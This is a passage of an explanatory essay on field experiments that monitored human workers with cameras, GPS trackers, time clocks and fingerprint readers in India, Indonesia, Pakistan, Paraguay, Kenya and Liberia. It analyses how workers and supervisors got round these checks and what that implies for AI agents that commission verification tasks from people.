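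At a 16% rejection rate, a day's work past the threshold would earn 42 rupees on average instead of 50. Absence still halved, so people can tolerate a fairly strict rubric when the rule is clear and they can gain from meeting it. On most of the days when the school was closed, the teacher had probably stayed at home and taken no photographs, so we shouldn't conclude that the cameras caught 81% of attempts to cheat.

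In the 54 clear cases, the photographs showed the teacher at school both before and after the visitor found the school closed. This is rubric gaming, because the photographs were genuine but covered only two moments of the day, and the teacher was absent in between.

Each visitor saw only one moment of the day, so the 4% is a better measure of lost time than of how many days were affected. If teachers who slipped out were gone for one hour of a six-hour day, a visitor arriving at random would catch them only one time in six, and 4% of visits would imply that teachers slipped out on about a quarter of all days. If they were gone for four hours, the figure would be about 6% of days. Either way, the lost teaching time was small compared with the 21-point gain in attendance, and some teachers may have had good reasons to leave.

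No teacher broke the seal on a camera. One teacher used the camera for another purpose, which was against the rules but not an attempt to fake attendance.

Teachers also had few opportunities to make excuses. If a camera broke, they had to call a hotline within 48 hours, and Seva Mandir credited them for the missing day and sent a replacement. Otherwise their pay was calculated automatically from the photographs. J-PAL contrasts this with a Kenyan preschool programme in which headmasters reported whether teachers had attended often enough to win a prize. Every headmaster reported that the teachers had, and absence did not fall.

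### Headmasters' excuses in Indonesia

A later trial in Indonesia combined photographs with human judgement. The government pays teachers in remote villages a hardship allowance as large as their base salary. *Does Performance Pay Enhance Social Accountability?* (Gaduh, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether schools would improve if villagers could affect how much of the allowance teachers received. The trial ran from 2016 to 2019 in 270 remote primary schools, randomly divided into four groups.

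One group of 67 schools carried on as before. In the others, villagers formed a committee that scored every teacher each month against an agreed list of duties. In 68 of these schools the scores had no effect on pay, and in another 67 they determined how much of the allowance a teacher received. In the remaining 68, only attendance affected the allowance, and teachers proved their attendance by taking selfies at the start and end of each day on a phone designed to resist tampering.

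In these camera schools, the committee met monthly to check the selfies, a handwritten attendance form, and any letters explaining absences. Each teacher started with 100 points. The committee deducted five for an unexcused absence, two for an ordinary excused absence, and up to one and a half for arriving late or leaving early. It deducted nothing if the headmaster said the teacher had been on an "off-school assignment". Teachers who kept at least 85 points received that percentage of their allowance, and those with fewer lost the whole allowance for the month.

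This made some excuses very valuable. A teacher with four unexcused absences had 80 points and received no allowance. If the headmaster reclassified one of those days as an off-school assignment, which didn't require altering any photographs, the teacher had 85 points and received 85% of the allowance. Civil-servant teachers had base salaries between about $108 and $408 a month, so a single excuse could be worth between $92 and $347.

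Officials applied the penalty rule correctly 97% of the time, and teachers in the camera schools lost an average of 10% of their allowance. In surprise visits after one year, attendance was 80% in the untreated schools and about 8 percentage points higher among teachers with the allowance. Attendance did not improve among teachers without the allowance, who had no money at stake.

The facilitators who helped run the scheme left at the end of 2017, and villagers they had trained took over. By early 2019, the attendance gain had vanished, but most of the improvement in learning remained, at 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.20 a year earlier. Parents in the camera schools were still spending more on education and meeting teachers more often, which may partly explain this. The later test scores are therefore poor evidence that teachers were still turning up more often.

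Excuses are a likely reason for the lost attendance gain. In the second year, headmasters in the camera schools attributed about 20 percentage points more of the absences to off-school assignments than headmasters in untreated schools did. (The paper gives the share in untreated schools as 28% in the text and 15% in a table.) The share attributed to sick and personal leave, for which a teacher could lose points, was about 14 percentage points lower. Gaduh and colleagues suspect that headmasters undermined the scheme by choosing excuses that would protect teachers' pay. They compare this with a scheme for nurses in India, where administrators granted more and more exempt days.

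However, off-school assignments rose by just as much in schools that had no cameras, where committees scored teachers but could not affect their pay. This counts against the explanation above, and also against the idea that tamper-resistant photographs pushed people from faking into making excuses. Headmasters may have wanted to spare their colleagues criticism at public meetings, or some of the assignments may have been real. Whatever the reason, in the camera schools an absence recorded as an assignment did not reduce the teacher's pay.

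Photographs seemed to help the committees withstand pressure. Where the allowance depended on the full score, committee members were 12 percentage points more likely to report pressure from the school to raise marks, and about 17 points more likely to report threats, than where no pay was at stake. The scores they gave rose over time, but teachers' work did not improve to match. In the schools with cameras, pressure was no more common than where no pay was at stake. Parents with little schooling may find it easier to stand up to a teacher over a missing photograph than over the quality of a lesson.

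The committees also had to be willing to impose penalties. Before the trial, the researchers had parents and teachers at 182 of the schools play a game in which they could punish people who contributed less than others to a shared fund. The first-year attendance gains in the camera schools came almost entirely from communities that were more willing to punish in the game.

### Inspectors with smartphones in Pakistan

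In Punjab, Pakistan, the monitored workers were themselves inspectors, who were supposed to visit every rural health clinic at least once a month and record which staff were present. Before the trial, only 23% of clinics had received their monthly inspection, and a doctor was present at only 24%.

*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a programme that replaced the inspectors' paper forms with a smartphone app. The app attached the time and location to every report, and inspectors had to take a photograph with all the staff they marked as present. Senior officials could see the reports immediately on an online dashboard. The researchers assigned 18 of 35 districts to the programme by lottery. Their survey teams made unannounced visits to 850 of the province's 2,496 clinics, once before the programme began and twice afterwards.

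In June 2012, about six months into the programme, 51.9% of clinics in the smartphone districts had received an inspection in the previous month, compared with 25.5% elsewhere. By October the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%. With only 35 districts, the later difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that the programme worked at first is good, but the evidence that it was still working after a year is much weaker. The surveyors relied on interviews with clinic staff and a register that the inspectors signed, which is less convincing than seeing an inspector arrive.

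The extra inspections did not clearly improve clinic staff's attendance. Some analyses found an increase among doctors but others did not, partly because doctors in the smartphone districts already had better attendance before the programme. A location record and a photograph can show that an inspector reached a clinic, but not that the visit achieved its purpose of getting doctors to come to work.

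How officials used the reports seems to have mattered more. The researchers had the dashboard highlight in red any clinic where an inspector had found three or more staff absent, without telling officials about this threshold. They then compared clinics just above the threshold with clinics just below it, where two staff had been absent. About two to four weeks later, doctors were present at 41.3% of the highlighted clinics and 23.6% of the others. This comparison used only 130 reports, and the researchers had considerable freedom to choose the period they examined. However, they found similar effects over many other periods and no such jump at thresholds where the colour did not change.

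Officials who saw an absence could not always punish it. *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) found that politicians in the province routinely protected doctors from sanctions.

### Genuine photographs of an arranged visit

The Pakistani trial also produced evidence of possible collusion. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2015) report in *Personalities and Public Sector Performance* that 13% of doctors were absent at both surprise visits during the programme, although inspectors had marked them present at every inspection.

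Their explanation is that an inspector telephones the doctor before coming, so the doctor travels to the clinic, poses for the photograph, and can then stay away until the next call. The time, location and faces in the picture are correct, but the inspection is useless as an independent check because the doctor could prepare for it.

This measure could wrongly implicate an honest inspector. Doctors in the study were present at 43% of surprise visits. If their attendance varied randomly from day to day, a doctor whose clinic had only one inspection would fit the pattern by chance about 14% of the time. With 12 inspections, the median in the smartphone districts, a doctor would almost never fit it by chance. But attendance may not be random. If the inspector always comes on Mondays, a doctor who works only on Mondays will look the same as one who is warned.

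Doctors who scored higher on personality tests for traits such as conscientiousness were less likely to show the pattern. Callen and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure captures real misconduct. This support is weaker than it seems, because conscientious doctors also attend more, and only doctors who miss both surprise visits can fit the pattern. The 13% is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what share of doctors colluded.

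### How much fabrication could have escaped notice

Of the three trials, the one in Udaipur gives by far the best evidence on fabrication, because its photographs can be compared with visits day by day. If a teacher had stayed at home and submitted convincing fakes, the visitor would have found the school closed on a day that the photographs recorded as valid. There were 88 such visits, so fabrication can account for at most 7% of the total.

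The true figure was probably far lower. The researchers had innocent explanations for 34 of these cases, such as a visit after closing time. The other 54 look like absences in the middle of the day. Forged photographs with false times would have left the same record, but no teacher broke a seal, so it is much more likely that the teachers left between two genuine photographs.

But the scheme also made fabrication unusually hard. To stage a valid day, a teacher had to gather at least eight children twice, five hours apart, with one of them holding the camera. By then the teacher had already made the journey and given up much of the day, so in terms of the earlier model, faking took nearly as much time and effort as honest work. By contrast, a worker who photographs a shop for an AI agent can usually go alone and use their own phone.

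The children and their parents also knew whether the school had been open, and a teacher from the same area who faked a photograph would have to face them afterwards. But someone who fakes a visit to a shop across town may never meet anyone who could contradict the photograph.

Teachers in Udaipur also expected to keep working for the same charity, which held their photographs, could fine them for tampering, and could send someone to the school. A teacher who faked a photograph risked a steady income for one day's pay, even if dismissals were rare. The Udaipur results are therefore consistent with considerably more fabrication among strangers hired for a single task.

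The Indonesian and Pakistani trials used phones, which makes them closer to current practice, but their main results concern attendance, inspections and learning. They don't show how many photographs were fake. Better image checks would not have prevented the manipulation suspected in either trial, which involved a headmaster excusing a missing photograph in one and an inspector giving warning of a photograph in the other.

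None of the trials randomly varied how hard the photographs were to fake, so we can't tell from them how many more people would have faked them if it had been easier. The trials also took place before image generators were widely available. They are limited evidence of how honest people will be now, because a fake that required a sealed film camera and eight cooperative children can be made by typing a sentence into a phone.

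## Experiments with GPS tracking

The app that Pakistan's clinic inspectors used attached a location to each photograph. Other employers collect only the location, since a tracker can send it without a photograph. Researchers have tested this kind of monitoring in randomized trials with farm advisers in Paraguay, minibus drivers in Nairobi and truck drivers in Liberia. In all three trials, workers did more of at least some of the things the device recorded, but the effects on the rest of their work were more mixed.

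### What a location record proves

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, and the phone or tracker containing it sends that position with the time. An accurate record proves that the device was at a certain place at a certain time, but it doesn't show whether the worker was carrying the device or did the task there. A requester has to assume both.

The worker who photographed the locked shop from across the road would have a flawless location record. So would a worker who stayed at home and gave the phone to a friend who was passing the shop. A single reading also can't show how long anyone stayed, so a series of readings is better. The Nairobi trackers took a reading every 30 seconds, so a vehicle's owner could follow its whole route.

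GPS tracking is better evidence of where a worker is when the tracker is wired into a vehicle than when it is a phone, which is much easier to separate from its owner. In Liberia, 98% of drivers always drove the same truck, so a tracker wired into the truck nearly always showed where the driver was.

Gaps in the record are harder to interpret than false readings. The Liberian trackers drew power from the truck's battery, which drivers often disconnect when they park so that nobody steals it. A tracker may therefore stop reporting because the driver is guarding against theft, the road has no mobile coverage, the device is faulty, or the driver doesn't want to be followed. An employer that treats every gap as a missed job will reject honest work, but ignoring gaps gives everyone an easy excuse. Liberian managers had already faced this problem when they asked drivers to phone in from the road,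 because patchy coverage gave any driver who was out of contact a good excuse.

### Farm visits in Paraguay

Paraguay's agriculture ministry employs about 200 advisers who visit farms, each serving around 80 farmers. In 2014 the government began giving some of them GPS phones that showed supervisors where they were and how long they stayed. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) evaluated the scheme in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* by randomly choosing which local offices would receive phones. Advisers earned no bonus for extra visits, and the worst penalty they faced was a reprimand.

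Interviewers measured the result by calling farmers and asking when the adviser had last come, so the measure did not rely on the phones. In the offices without phones, 27% of farmers had received a visit in the previous week. The phones raised this by about 6 percentage points, and the effect was much the same in a second round of calls in April and May 2015.

Visits were about one minute shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the advisers do not appear to have fitted in more visits by cutting each one short. Farmers' satisfaction with their advisers was 0.13 standard deviations higher, just short of statistical significance. Dal Bó and colleagues had also planned to measure farmers' profits and knowledge, but dropped the idea as impractical before the trial began, so the results don't show whether their crops did better.

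The advisers' visits more likely increased because of supervision than because the phones made the job easier, for example by letting advisers send a specialist a picture of a diseased plant. Supervisors received the same phones and had farmers of their own to visit, but their visits did not increase.

Before the lottery, the researchers also asked supervisors in the larger offices which half of their staff should get phones. Among the advisers the supervisors picked, a phone raised the share of farmers visited by 15.4 percentage points. Among the others, it lowered the share by 3.6 points, which could be chance. Supervisors seem to have known who was slacking. An AI agent hiring a stranger knows only what it can learn from a rating.

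Farmers' answers are a reasonable independent check, except that the advisers supplied the telephone numbers. Of the farmers who completed an interview, 30% did not confirm that they worked with the adviser who had listed them, even though interviewers read out the name if the farmer didn't mention it. Some calls may have reached the wrong member of a household, and some farmers may have stopped using the service, so 30% is not a rate of fabrication. Still, it suggests caution about any check that relies on contacts the worker chose. The advisers handed over their lists before most of the phones arrived, so padded lists are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

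### Minibuses in Nairobi

Owners of Nairobi's minibuses, called matatus, hire drivers by the day. The driver collects the fares, owes the owner a target of about $30, and keeps the rest. Because the owner pays for repairs, a driver stuck in traffic gains by taking a rough side road, even if it damages the minibus.

In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) tested whether tracking would help by fitting trackers to 255 minibuses, each belonging to an owner with only one vehicle. They randomly chose which owners could see the data on a phone app for six months. Drivers in both groups knew about the tracker, but the researchers did not tell them whether the owner had access. Any effect of being recorded would be the same in both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the employer read the record.

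An earlier working paper, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), gives the results month by month. By the sixth month, drivers whose owners had the app kept their engines on for almost an hour and a half longer each day, an increase of 9.9%. Their minibuses also covered about 12 more kilometres a day, so much of the extra time was probably spent driving rather than waiting in a queue with the engine on. Drivers stayed closer to their licensed routes, and repair costs fell by 46%, or about $2 a day.

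The tracker did not record repairs, so this improvement went beyond what it measured. Owners' profits also rose, by about $4.50 a day in the fourth and fifth months. In the sixth month the gain was only $1.80 a day and could have been due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the increase would have lasted.

The same app had a separate screen listing every time the driver sped, braked hard, accelerated sharply or took a corner too fast. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2019), found that the number of these alerts did not change significantly. The researchers then paid some drivers directly for driving safely. Violations fell, but the improvement disappeared when the payments stopped.

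The same device recorded speeding and driving on bad roads, and showed both to the same owners. Only the driving on bad roads changed, most likely because owners paid for the damage it caused but saw less to gain from preventing speeding. This fits deterrence theory, which predicts that a record changes behaviour only if someone acts on it. Collecting location data is therefore unlikely to help a requester who never looks at it.

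The trial also gives some indirect evidence on false reporting. The trackers did not count passengers, so drivers could still hide part of the day's fares from the owner. Drivers told the researchers their takings confidentially by text message. On days when they did not report beating the target, they kept about $7 that they owed the owner. With the app, the amount they hid fell by about $1 a day, or 16%. Kelley and colleagues suggested in 2019 that owners could estimate takings from the mileage. But in the 2021 paper, owners with the app were no more likely to say they knew the day's revenue. The researchers also now describe the missing money as income a driver needs to live on, rather than as lying. The drop in hidden fares may be real, but its explanation is uncertain.

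Drivers worked longer for about the same money, which the 2021 paper estimates made the job worth about 7% less to them. But 98% of drivers said at the end that they preferred driving with the device, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). Schönholzer attributes this to careful drivers having struggled to convince suspicious owners that they had done what they were supposed to. Honest workers may accept a fair amount of surveillance in return for good evidence that protects them from false accusations.

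### Trucks in Liberia

Liberian truck drivers are out of sight for a day or more at a time, on dirt roads that turn to mud in the rain. A late truck may have been stuck, or its driver may have stopped for a long lunch or carried paying passengers. In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, De Rochambeau (2017) recruited 62 firms with 152 trucks and offered free trackers for a random selection of the trucks, which eventually numbered 123, so that managers could follow them online.

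De Rochambeau estimates that the trackers made monitored drivers 58% faster from departure to arrival, partly because they took shorter breaks. Accidents and maintenance costs did not clearly change, but the maintenance estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of more than $400 a month. The trucks had previously cost an average of $609 a month to maintain.

The 58% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Only the treatment group had trackers, so the speeds for both groups come from interviews in which managers and drivers recalled how long trips took. Their accounts agree fairly well, which is reassuring because managers had reason to overstate the device's benefits and drivers had reason to understate them. But the 58% applies to trucks that actually received a tracker. In de Rochambeau's preferred analysis, the simpler comparison between all trucks the lottery selected and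 all those it did not gives a gain of 8.5 kilometres an hour, which could be due to chance. Trackers also supposedly cut the share of trip time spent on breaks by about 25 percentage points, but drivers had reported spending only 13% of their time on breaks before the experiment. Both can be true only if breaks would otherwise have become much longer. It is believable that trackers reduced breaks, but not by this much.

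Drivers with trackers reported spending a smaller share of each trip stuck in mud, by about 9 percentage points, even though trackers don't affect road conditions. De Rochambeau thinks that they were adjusting their answers because of the tracker. If so, drivers without trackers had probably been blaming mud for stops that had other causes. This estimate is imprecise too, but it suggests that location records may help in checking excuses. The records don't show why a truck stopped, but they show where, which could cast doubt on a driver's claim to have been stuck in mud if the truck was outside a roadside bar.

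### The drivers who got worse

Although the trackers were free, mechanics had installed them on only 80 of the 123 selected trucks by the end of the study. De Rochambeau argues that managers chose not to monitor drivers they trusted, and the evidence favours this explanation. Drivers who received trackers had previously been slower, broken more rules and had worse relationships with their managers. Some drivers may have dodged the installation, since they disliked the trackers and mechanics had to try to arrange appointments with them before contacting the manager. But if that explained the missing trackers, the drivers with most to hide should have been the least likely to receive one.

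Why would a manager turn down a free tracker? De Rochambeau's answer adapts a model by Bénabou and Tirole, in which some people work hard partly to show that they would do so without being watched. A simplified version of the formula for average effort is

effort = a + bm + μ/(1 + m²),

where *m* is the amount of monitoring, *a* is the effort people make for its own sake, *b* is how strongly they respond to being watched, and *μ* is how much they care about the manager's opinion of their motives. Without monitoring, effort is a + μ. At *m* = 1 it is a + b + μ/2. Monitoring has added *b* but destroyed half of the effort that went into making a good impression, because the manager can no longer tell a willing worker from a watched one. Effort falls if *μ* is more than twice *b*.

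To test this, de Rochambeau used drivers' earlier records to estimate how likely each was to receive a tracker, and divided them into three groups. The group least likely to receive one contained the best drivers. In that group, managers gave drivers who were assigned a tracker lower marks for following rules and looking after the truck. Such drivers also said they liked the firm less. Across all drivers, the marks barely changed, so the average doesn't show the drop among the best drivers. VoxDev's *How monitoring workers can backfire* (2023), a later summary of the research, reports that monitoring increased effort on average but broke trust between managers and good drivers.

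The experiment compares drivers assigned a tracker with drivers not assigned one, but many of the good drivers who were assigned one never had it installed. Some of the harm would therefore have to come from the offer alone, which the model does not explain. That is possible, since interviewers had told the drivers what the trackers were for, and a driver might resent a manager who had signed up. The marks are also managers' opinions on a scale of 0 to 10, from a small number of firms. I would treat the result as a plausible warning that tracking can make good workers perform worse, not as a measure of how much worse.

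### More work, or only more recorded work?

| Trial | What the device recorded | Change in recorded work | Change in other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Advisers' locations and time at each stop | 6 points more farmers visited in the past week | Visits about as long, farmers perhaps more satisfied |
| Nairobi | Location, hours, distance and safety alerts | Hours up 9.9%, less driving off the route, safety alerts unchanged | Repair costs down 46%, revenue about the same |
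| Liberia | Trucks' locations | Trips faster, by an uncertain amount | No clear change on average, worse rule-following and truck care among the best drivers |

In Paraguay and Nairobi, workers did more of the actual job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests this was because the recorded activity brought much of the unrecorded benefit with it. An adviser who has driven 12 kilometres to a farm has already done the tiresome part, and giving the advice takes little more effort. A minibus driver who keeps to the paved route puts less strain on the suspension without any further effort.

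The Liberian result is less encouraging, because hurrying can compete with taking care of a truck. That alone could explain why care declined, without any damage to motivation. But the decline appeared among the best drivers, who also had a lower opinion of the firm, and this points towards crowding out. The clearest sign of crowding out would be monitored workers doing less of what the device records, and none of the three trials found that convincingly. The closest was a drop in visits among the Paraguayan advisers whom supervisors had not picked, which was small enough to be due to chance.

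How an employer uses the record may also affect work the record leaves out. *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* describes a field experiment in Kenya that made the monitor's activity more visible to remote workers without changing their pay or the monitoring technology. The workers improved on parts of the task they weren't directly paid for. People who can see that someone is reading their work may assume that the reader will notice things that aren't on the rubric.

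A newer trial with minibus drivers in Ethiopia instead varied the consequences of the tracking data. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) put trackers in every vehicle and counted alerts for speeding and harsh braking. In the control group, neither drivers nor owners received any of this data. In a second group, the researchers posted each driver's safety score weekly for six weeks in a Telegram chat that the other drivers could read. A third group had money at stake. Unlike the Nairobi trial, this design separates the effects of reputation and pay. The public score also resembles the ratings on online marketplaces.

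### When workers carry their own phones

The workers in these trials did not own the devices that tracked them. Paraguay's government supplied the phones, the Nairobi researchers hid their trackers under the dashboard to prevent tampering, and mechanics wired the Liberian trackers into the truck. Someone hired through an app normally uses their own phone. They control its settings and software, can switch it off or lend it to someone else, and may be able to make it report a false location.

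This affects how useful a location record is. In the earlier example, a worker paid $25 for a trip to a shop that cost them $15 could fake the evidence for $1, and the verifier had to catch 56% of fakes to make honesty pay. Suppose the requester also demands a location record, and the cheapest way to fake it is to pay a friend $5 to carry the phone past the shop. Faking now costs $6, and the verifier needs to catch only 36% of fakes. But if the worker can falsify the phone's position at no extra cost, the verifier still needs to catch 56%, so the location record doesn't help the requester and may give them a false sense of security.

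An employer also accumulates records. A supervisor who has seen an adviser's movements for six months can notice that every Friday looks the same and ring a farmer to ask about it. The buyer of a single $25 job sees one reading from an unfamiliar phone, with no usual pattern to compare it with and often nobody else to ask.

Older research on American trucking suggests that ownership matters in another way. Baker and Hubbard, whose work Kelley and colleagues discuss, used historical data to show that shipping companies relied more on drivers they employed, and less on drivers who owned their trucks, as on-board computers spread. Drivers who own their trucks have a reason to look after them even when nobody is watching, so tracking is most useful for drivers who don't own theirs. The worker sent to check a shop owns the phone, so the requester doesn't control the tracking device, and the worker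 loses nothing if the map is wrong.

All three trials measured how tracking changed work, but their main results don't include how often location records were false. The Udaipur researchers could compare a photograph with what a visitor saw at the same school on the same day. An equivalent test of GPS would send someone unannounced to check whether workers were at the locations their own phones recorded.

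## Experiments with fingerprints and time clocks

A time clock or fingerprint reader fixed inside a workplace is harder to hand to someone else than a phone is, because the worker has to turn up to use it. Researchers in India tested such machines on government nurses, staff at larger health centres and people who treat tuberculosis. Attendance improved in all three trials, at least for a while. How long the improvement lasted, and for whom, seems to have depended more on how managers responded to the recorded absences than on the machines.

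### Nurses and time clocks in Udaipur

After its success with teachers and cameras, Seva Mandir turned to the government nurses who ran small rural clinics in the same district. The clinics should have opened six hours a day, six days a week, but a survey in 2002 and 2003 found them closed 56% of the time. The nurse was working elsewhere in the area on only 12% of those occasions.

The charity, Seva Mandir, had no power over government staff, so it recorded the nurses' attendance and passed the results to the health administration, which decided whether to accept their excuses and whether to cut their pay. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated the arrangement in 100 clinics. A single nurse worked at 72 of them, and a lottery picked 33 of these for monitoring on Mondays, when the district had told every nurse to stay at her clinic instead of attending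 meetings or visiting villages. The other 28 clinics had a second nurse on a yearly contract, and Seva Mandir monitored that nurse three days a week at 16 of them.

A monitored nurse had to sign a register fixed to the clinic wall and stamp it with the date and time at 9 a.m., between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and at 3 p.m. A locked case and a password protected the stamping machine. From February 2006, a nurse who was absent on more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence. After a second such month, she would be suspended.

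Field officers made unannounced visits to clinics with and without machines. Between May and October 2006, they found the nurse present on 59% of Mondays in the monitored single-nurse clinics and 30% in the comparison clinics. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups.

The first comparison is imprecise. Visits to the comparison clinics did not begin until September, and the estimated gap of 28 points has a margin of error of about 29 points either way. Across all days of the week, the gap was 24 points with a margin of about 18, so the early improvement was probably real. The gap across all days also suggests that nurses were not simply moving their working days to Monday.

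The monitored nurses' attendance fell steeply over the period these averages cover, from 60% of Mondays in October 2006 to about 25% in July 2007. Nurses without machines were present on about 35% of Mondays that July. The initial gap between the groups closed partly because attendance among the nurses without machines had risen. The contract nurses' attendance also fell, from over 60% of monitored days in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007.

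### How the absences disappeared from the register

According to Seva Mandir's own records, in February 2006 the contract nurses were at work for the full day on about 50% of monitored days and for half the day on another 5%. They were absent without an excuse on almost 20% and on ordinary leave on 5%. They had an approved excuse on about 17% and a faulty machine on about 3%.

Over the following months, recorded presence fell, matching what the visitors found. Recorded absence did not rise, but the nurses logged more exempt days and more machine problems, a trend that Banerjee and colleagues chart without giving totals. Few nurses lost pay in the later months, although more of them were missing. An official who looked only at unexcused absences would have thought the scheme was working as well as before.

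The machine problems were partly deliberate. A nurse with a faulty machine had to report it within 24 hours, and nobody monitored her until Seva Mandir had repaired or replaced it. A staff member had to meet her at the clinic to do this, so she could prolong the gap in monitoring by staying away. Seva Mandir found it increasingly hard to reach nurses who had reported a fault. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses told the charity that they would do this. In September 2007, after the main evaluation had ended, Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to bring a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days.

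Nurses needed their supervisors' help, or at least indifference, to get excuses approved. They had real duties outside the clinic, such as immunisation and health surveys. An excused day counted as a day present, so under the 50% rule one excuse could be worth several days' pay. A nurse who missed three of a month's four Mondays would lose pay for all three and risk suspension if it happened again. If her supervisor excused one of them, her absences fell to exactly half, and she lost nothing.

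The nurses' outside work could have increased, so Banerjee and colleagues asked the administration for its list of exempt days. The central office did not keep one, and the supervisors would not share theirs. The researchers did find that there were no more official meetings than before. The increase was in days recorded as "surveys" and "immunization work", which nobody could check. Excuses that the head of the district health administration had already ruled out, such as time spent encouraging people to undergo sterilisation, also reappeared in the registers. In the single-nurse clinics, exempt days increased on Mondays, when nurses should have had no outside work.

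This doesn't prove that any particular excuse was false. Supervisors may have sent nurses on field work knowing they would stay at home, or nurses may have invented the work and supervisors let it pass. Banerjee and colleagues treat these as much the same, since attendance suffers equally. The remedies would differ, though, because more careful checking might stop a supervisor from overlooking false excuses but would not help if the supervisor was supplying them.

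### Why the supervisors gave way

The head of the district proposed the scheme. The health officials who ran it could hardly refuse, but they had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Cancelling it would have been embarrassing, because it only required nurses to come to work half the time. By granting exemptions, the officials could keep the rule in place while making sure it rarely applied. The district head then had no grounds for disciplining either the nurses or the officials.

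Ignorance probably doesn't explain the exemptions, because they continued after Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs showing that the number of exempt days was rising.

Patients did not put much pressure on officials either. When the clinics were open, visitors found fewer than one patient there on average, and better attendance by nurses did not bring in more patients. Most people in the area already paid private doctors or traditional healers. Those who wanted a better public clinic could complain only to a state politician who represented many villages with other priorities.

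J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such systems quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over the incentives. One trial can't support so general a rule, and a scheme without exemptions would have docked nurses' pay for days they spent vaccinating children. Limiting how many excuses a supervisor can approve would be more reasonable, and the government of Karnataka, in southern India, tried this next.

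### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka

Karnataka's primary health centres are larger than the Udaipur clinics and employ doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory technicians and clerks. Staff signed a paper register, and anyone who had been away for several days could fill in the missing signatures when they came back. Before the trial, doctors were present on 36% of surprise visits.

In 2010 the state designed a system in which staff pressed a thumb on a reader when they arrived and when they left. A phone attached to the reader sent the records to the state capital each day. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, evaluated the system in 322 centres, 140 of which were chosen by lottery to receive the machines. They made seven rounds of unannounced visits between August 2011 and November 2012.

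The government limited exemptions for work outside the centre to five days a month for doctors, two for staff nurses and three for everyone else. The doctor in charge approved these days, including the doctor's own. Any further exemptions needed the consent of a sub-district health officer. The state repeatedly told these officers to give it rarely, but they approved almost every request. The few refusals concerned junior staff and obvious misconduct, such as an absence lasting several weeks.

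The planned penalty was to subtract unexplained absences from a worker's paid leave, which staff could otherwise exchange for cash. Civil service rules required an official to send the worker a memo, wait for an explanation and use up the less valuable kind of leave first. Taking the more valuable kind required a second notice, another wait for a reply, a recommendation to a director in a different office and a request to a third department. The sub-district officers never seriously tried to impose the penalty.

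| Staff | Present in centres without readers | Change in centres with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 30.9% | 1.4 points higher, which could be chance |
| Nurses, technicians and pharmacists | 40.1% | 7.3 points higher |
| All staff, including clerks | 39.6% | 3.4 points higher |

These results are hard to explain with the simplest version of deterrence theory, because nurses, technicians and pharmacists came to work more often even though nobody lost any leave. Dhaliwal and Hanna think that these staff cared about how their superiors saw them. Sub-district officers said they expected a nurse to be present 23 or 24 days a month but a doctor only 16, so absence did more harm to a nurse's reputation. The fingerprint readers made no difference to how often visitors found at least one doctor or nurse at the centre, which suggests that nurses mostly added hours when the doctor was there to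 see them.

Staff may also have changed their behaviour because they expected the penalties to arrive eventually. The government had announced that it would use the records to enforce its leave rules and expand the system the following year. The improvement held up for about ten months and appeared to shrink in the last round of visits, as the pilot wound down, though that decline could be chance. A credible threat may change behaviour for a while, even if nobody carries it out.

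Much of the gain came in the mornings, and nurses said they had started catching earlier buses. But *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that doctors made up for arriving earlier by being away more later in the day. Doctors also had better alternatives, so they had little to lose from a penalty. One in five centres had a vacant post for a doctor, private hospitals paid well, and many government doctors already ran a private practice.

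### Mistakes in the fingerprint records

Dhaliwal and Hanna also compared the fingerprint records with what their visitors saw. Forty-three percent of the staff whom visitors found at work left no fingerprint that day. About 7% of the staff whom visitors did not find had a record showing at least five and a half hours at the centre.

The fingerprint system was better than the photographs of teachers in Udaipur at catching absence, but far worse at recording attendance. The equipment was working on only 66% of visits. When it wasn't, the phone was usually missing or uncharged. Some staff with working equipment may not have bothered to use it because its records had no consequences.

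If officials had deducted leave on the basis of these records alone, they would have punished many people for days they had worked. Their reluctance was partly justified, since records this poor make some exemptions necessary. But when nearly half of the staff at work record no fingerprint, a false claim that the reader was broken sounds plausible.

Dhaliwal and Hanna infer that the 7% had worked their hours outside the official working day. Some may instead have scanned their fingerprints in the morning, left, and returned to scan them again, as some Udaipur teachers seem to have done with the camera. Either way, few of the absent staff had records showing them as present, and asking for an exemption was much easier than faking attendance.

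### Healthier babies and missing benefits

To find out whether patients benefited, the researchers interviewed about 780 women who had recently given birth in four of the five districts. In areas without the readers, 17.7% of babies had a low birth weight, and in areas with them the share was 4.6 percentage points lower. Women were also 10.6 percentage points more likely to have received the recommended iron and folic acid tablets, from a starting level of 39%. A pharmacist has to be at the centre to hand out tablets, so better attendance plausibly led to better care.

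The evidence on birth weight is weaker. Mothers reported the weights themselves, the difference could fairly easily be due to chance, and it is larger than earlier research on iron supplements would suggest.

Some changes were less welcome. The share of births at the health centres fell by 8 percentage points, from 29%, while the share at large public and private hospitals rose by 10. This may be because nurses who spent more time with patients got better at referring risky pregnancies, or because doctors sent women to hospitals where the doctors had private work. Women in the areas with fingerprint readers paid more to give birth, and the increase was about the same at the health centre as elsewhere.

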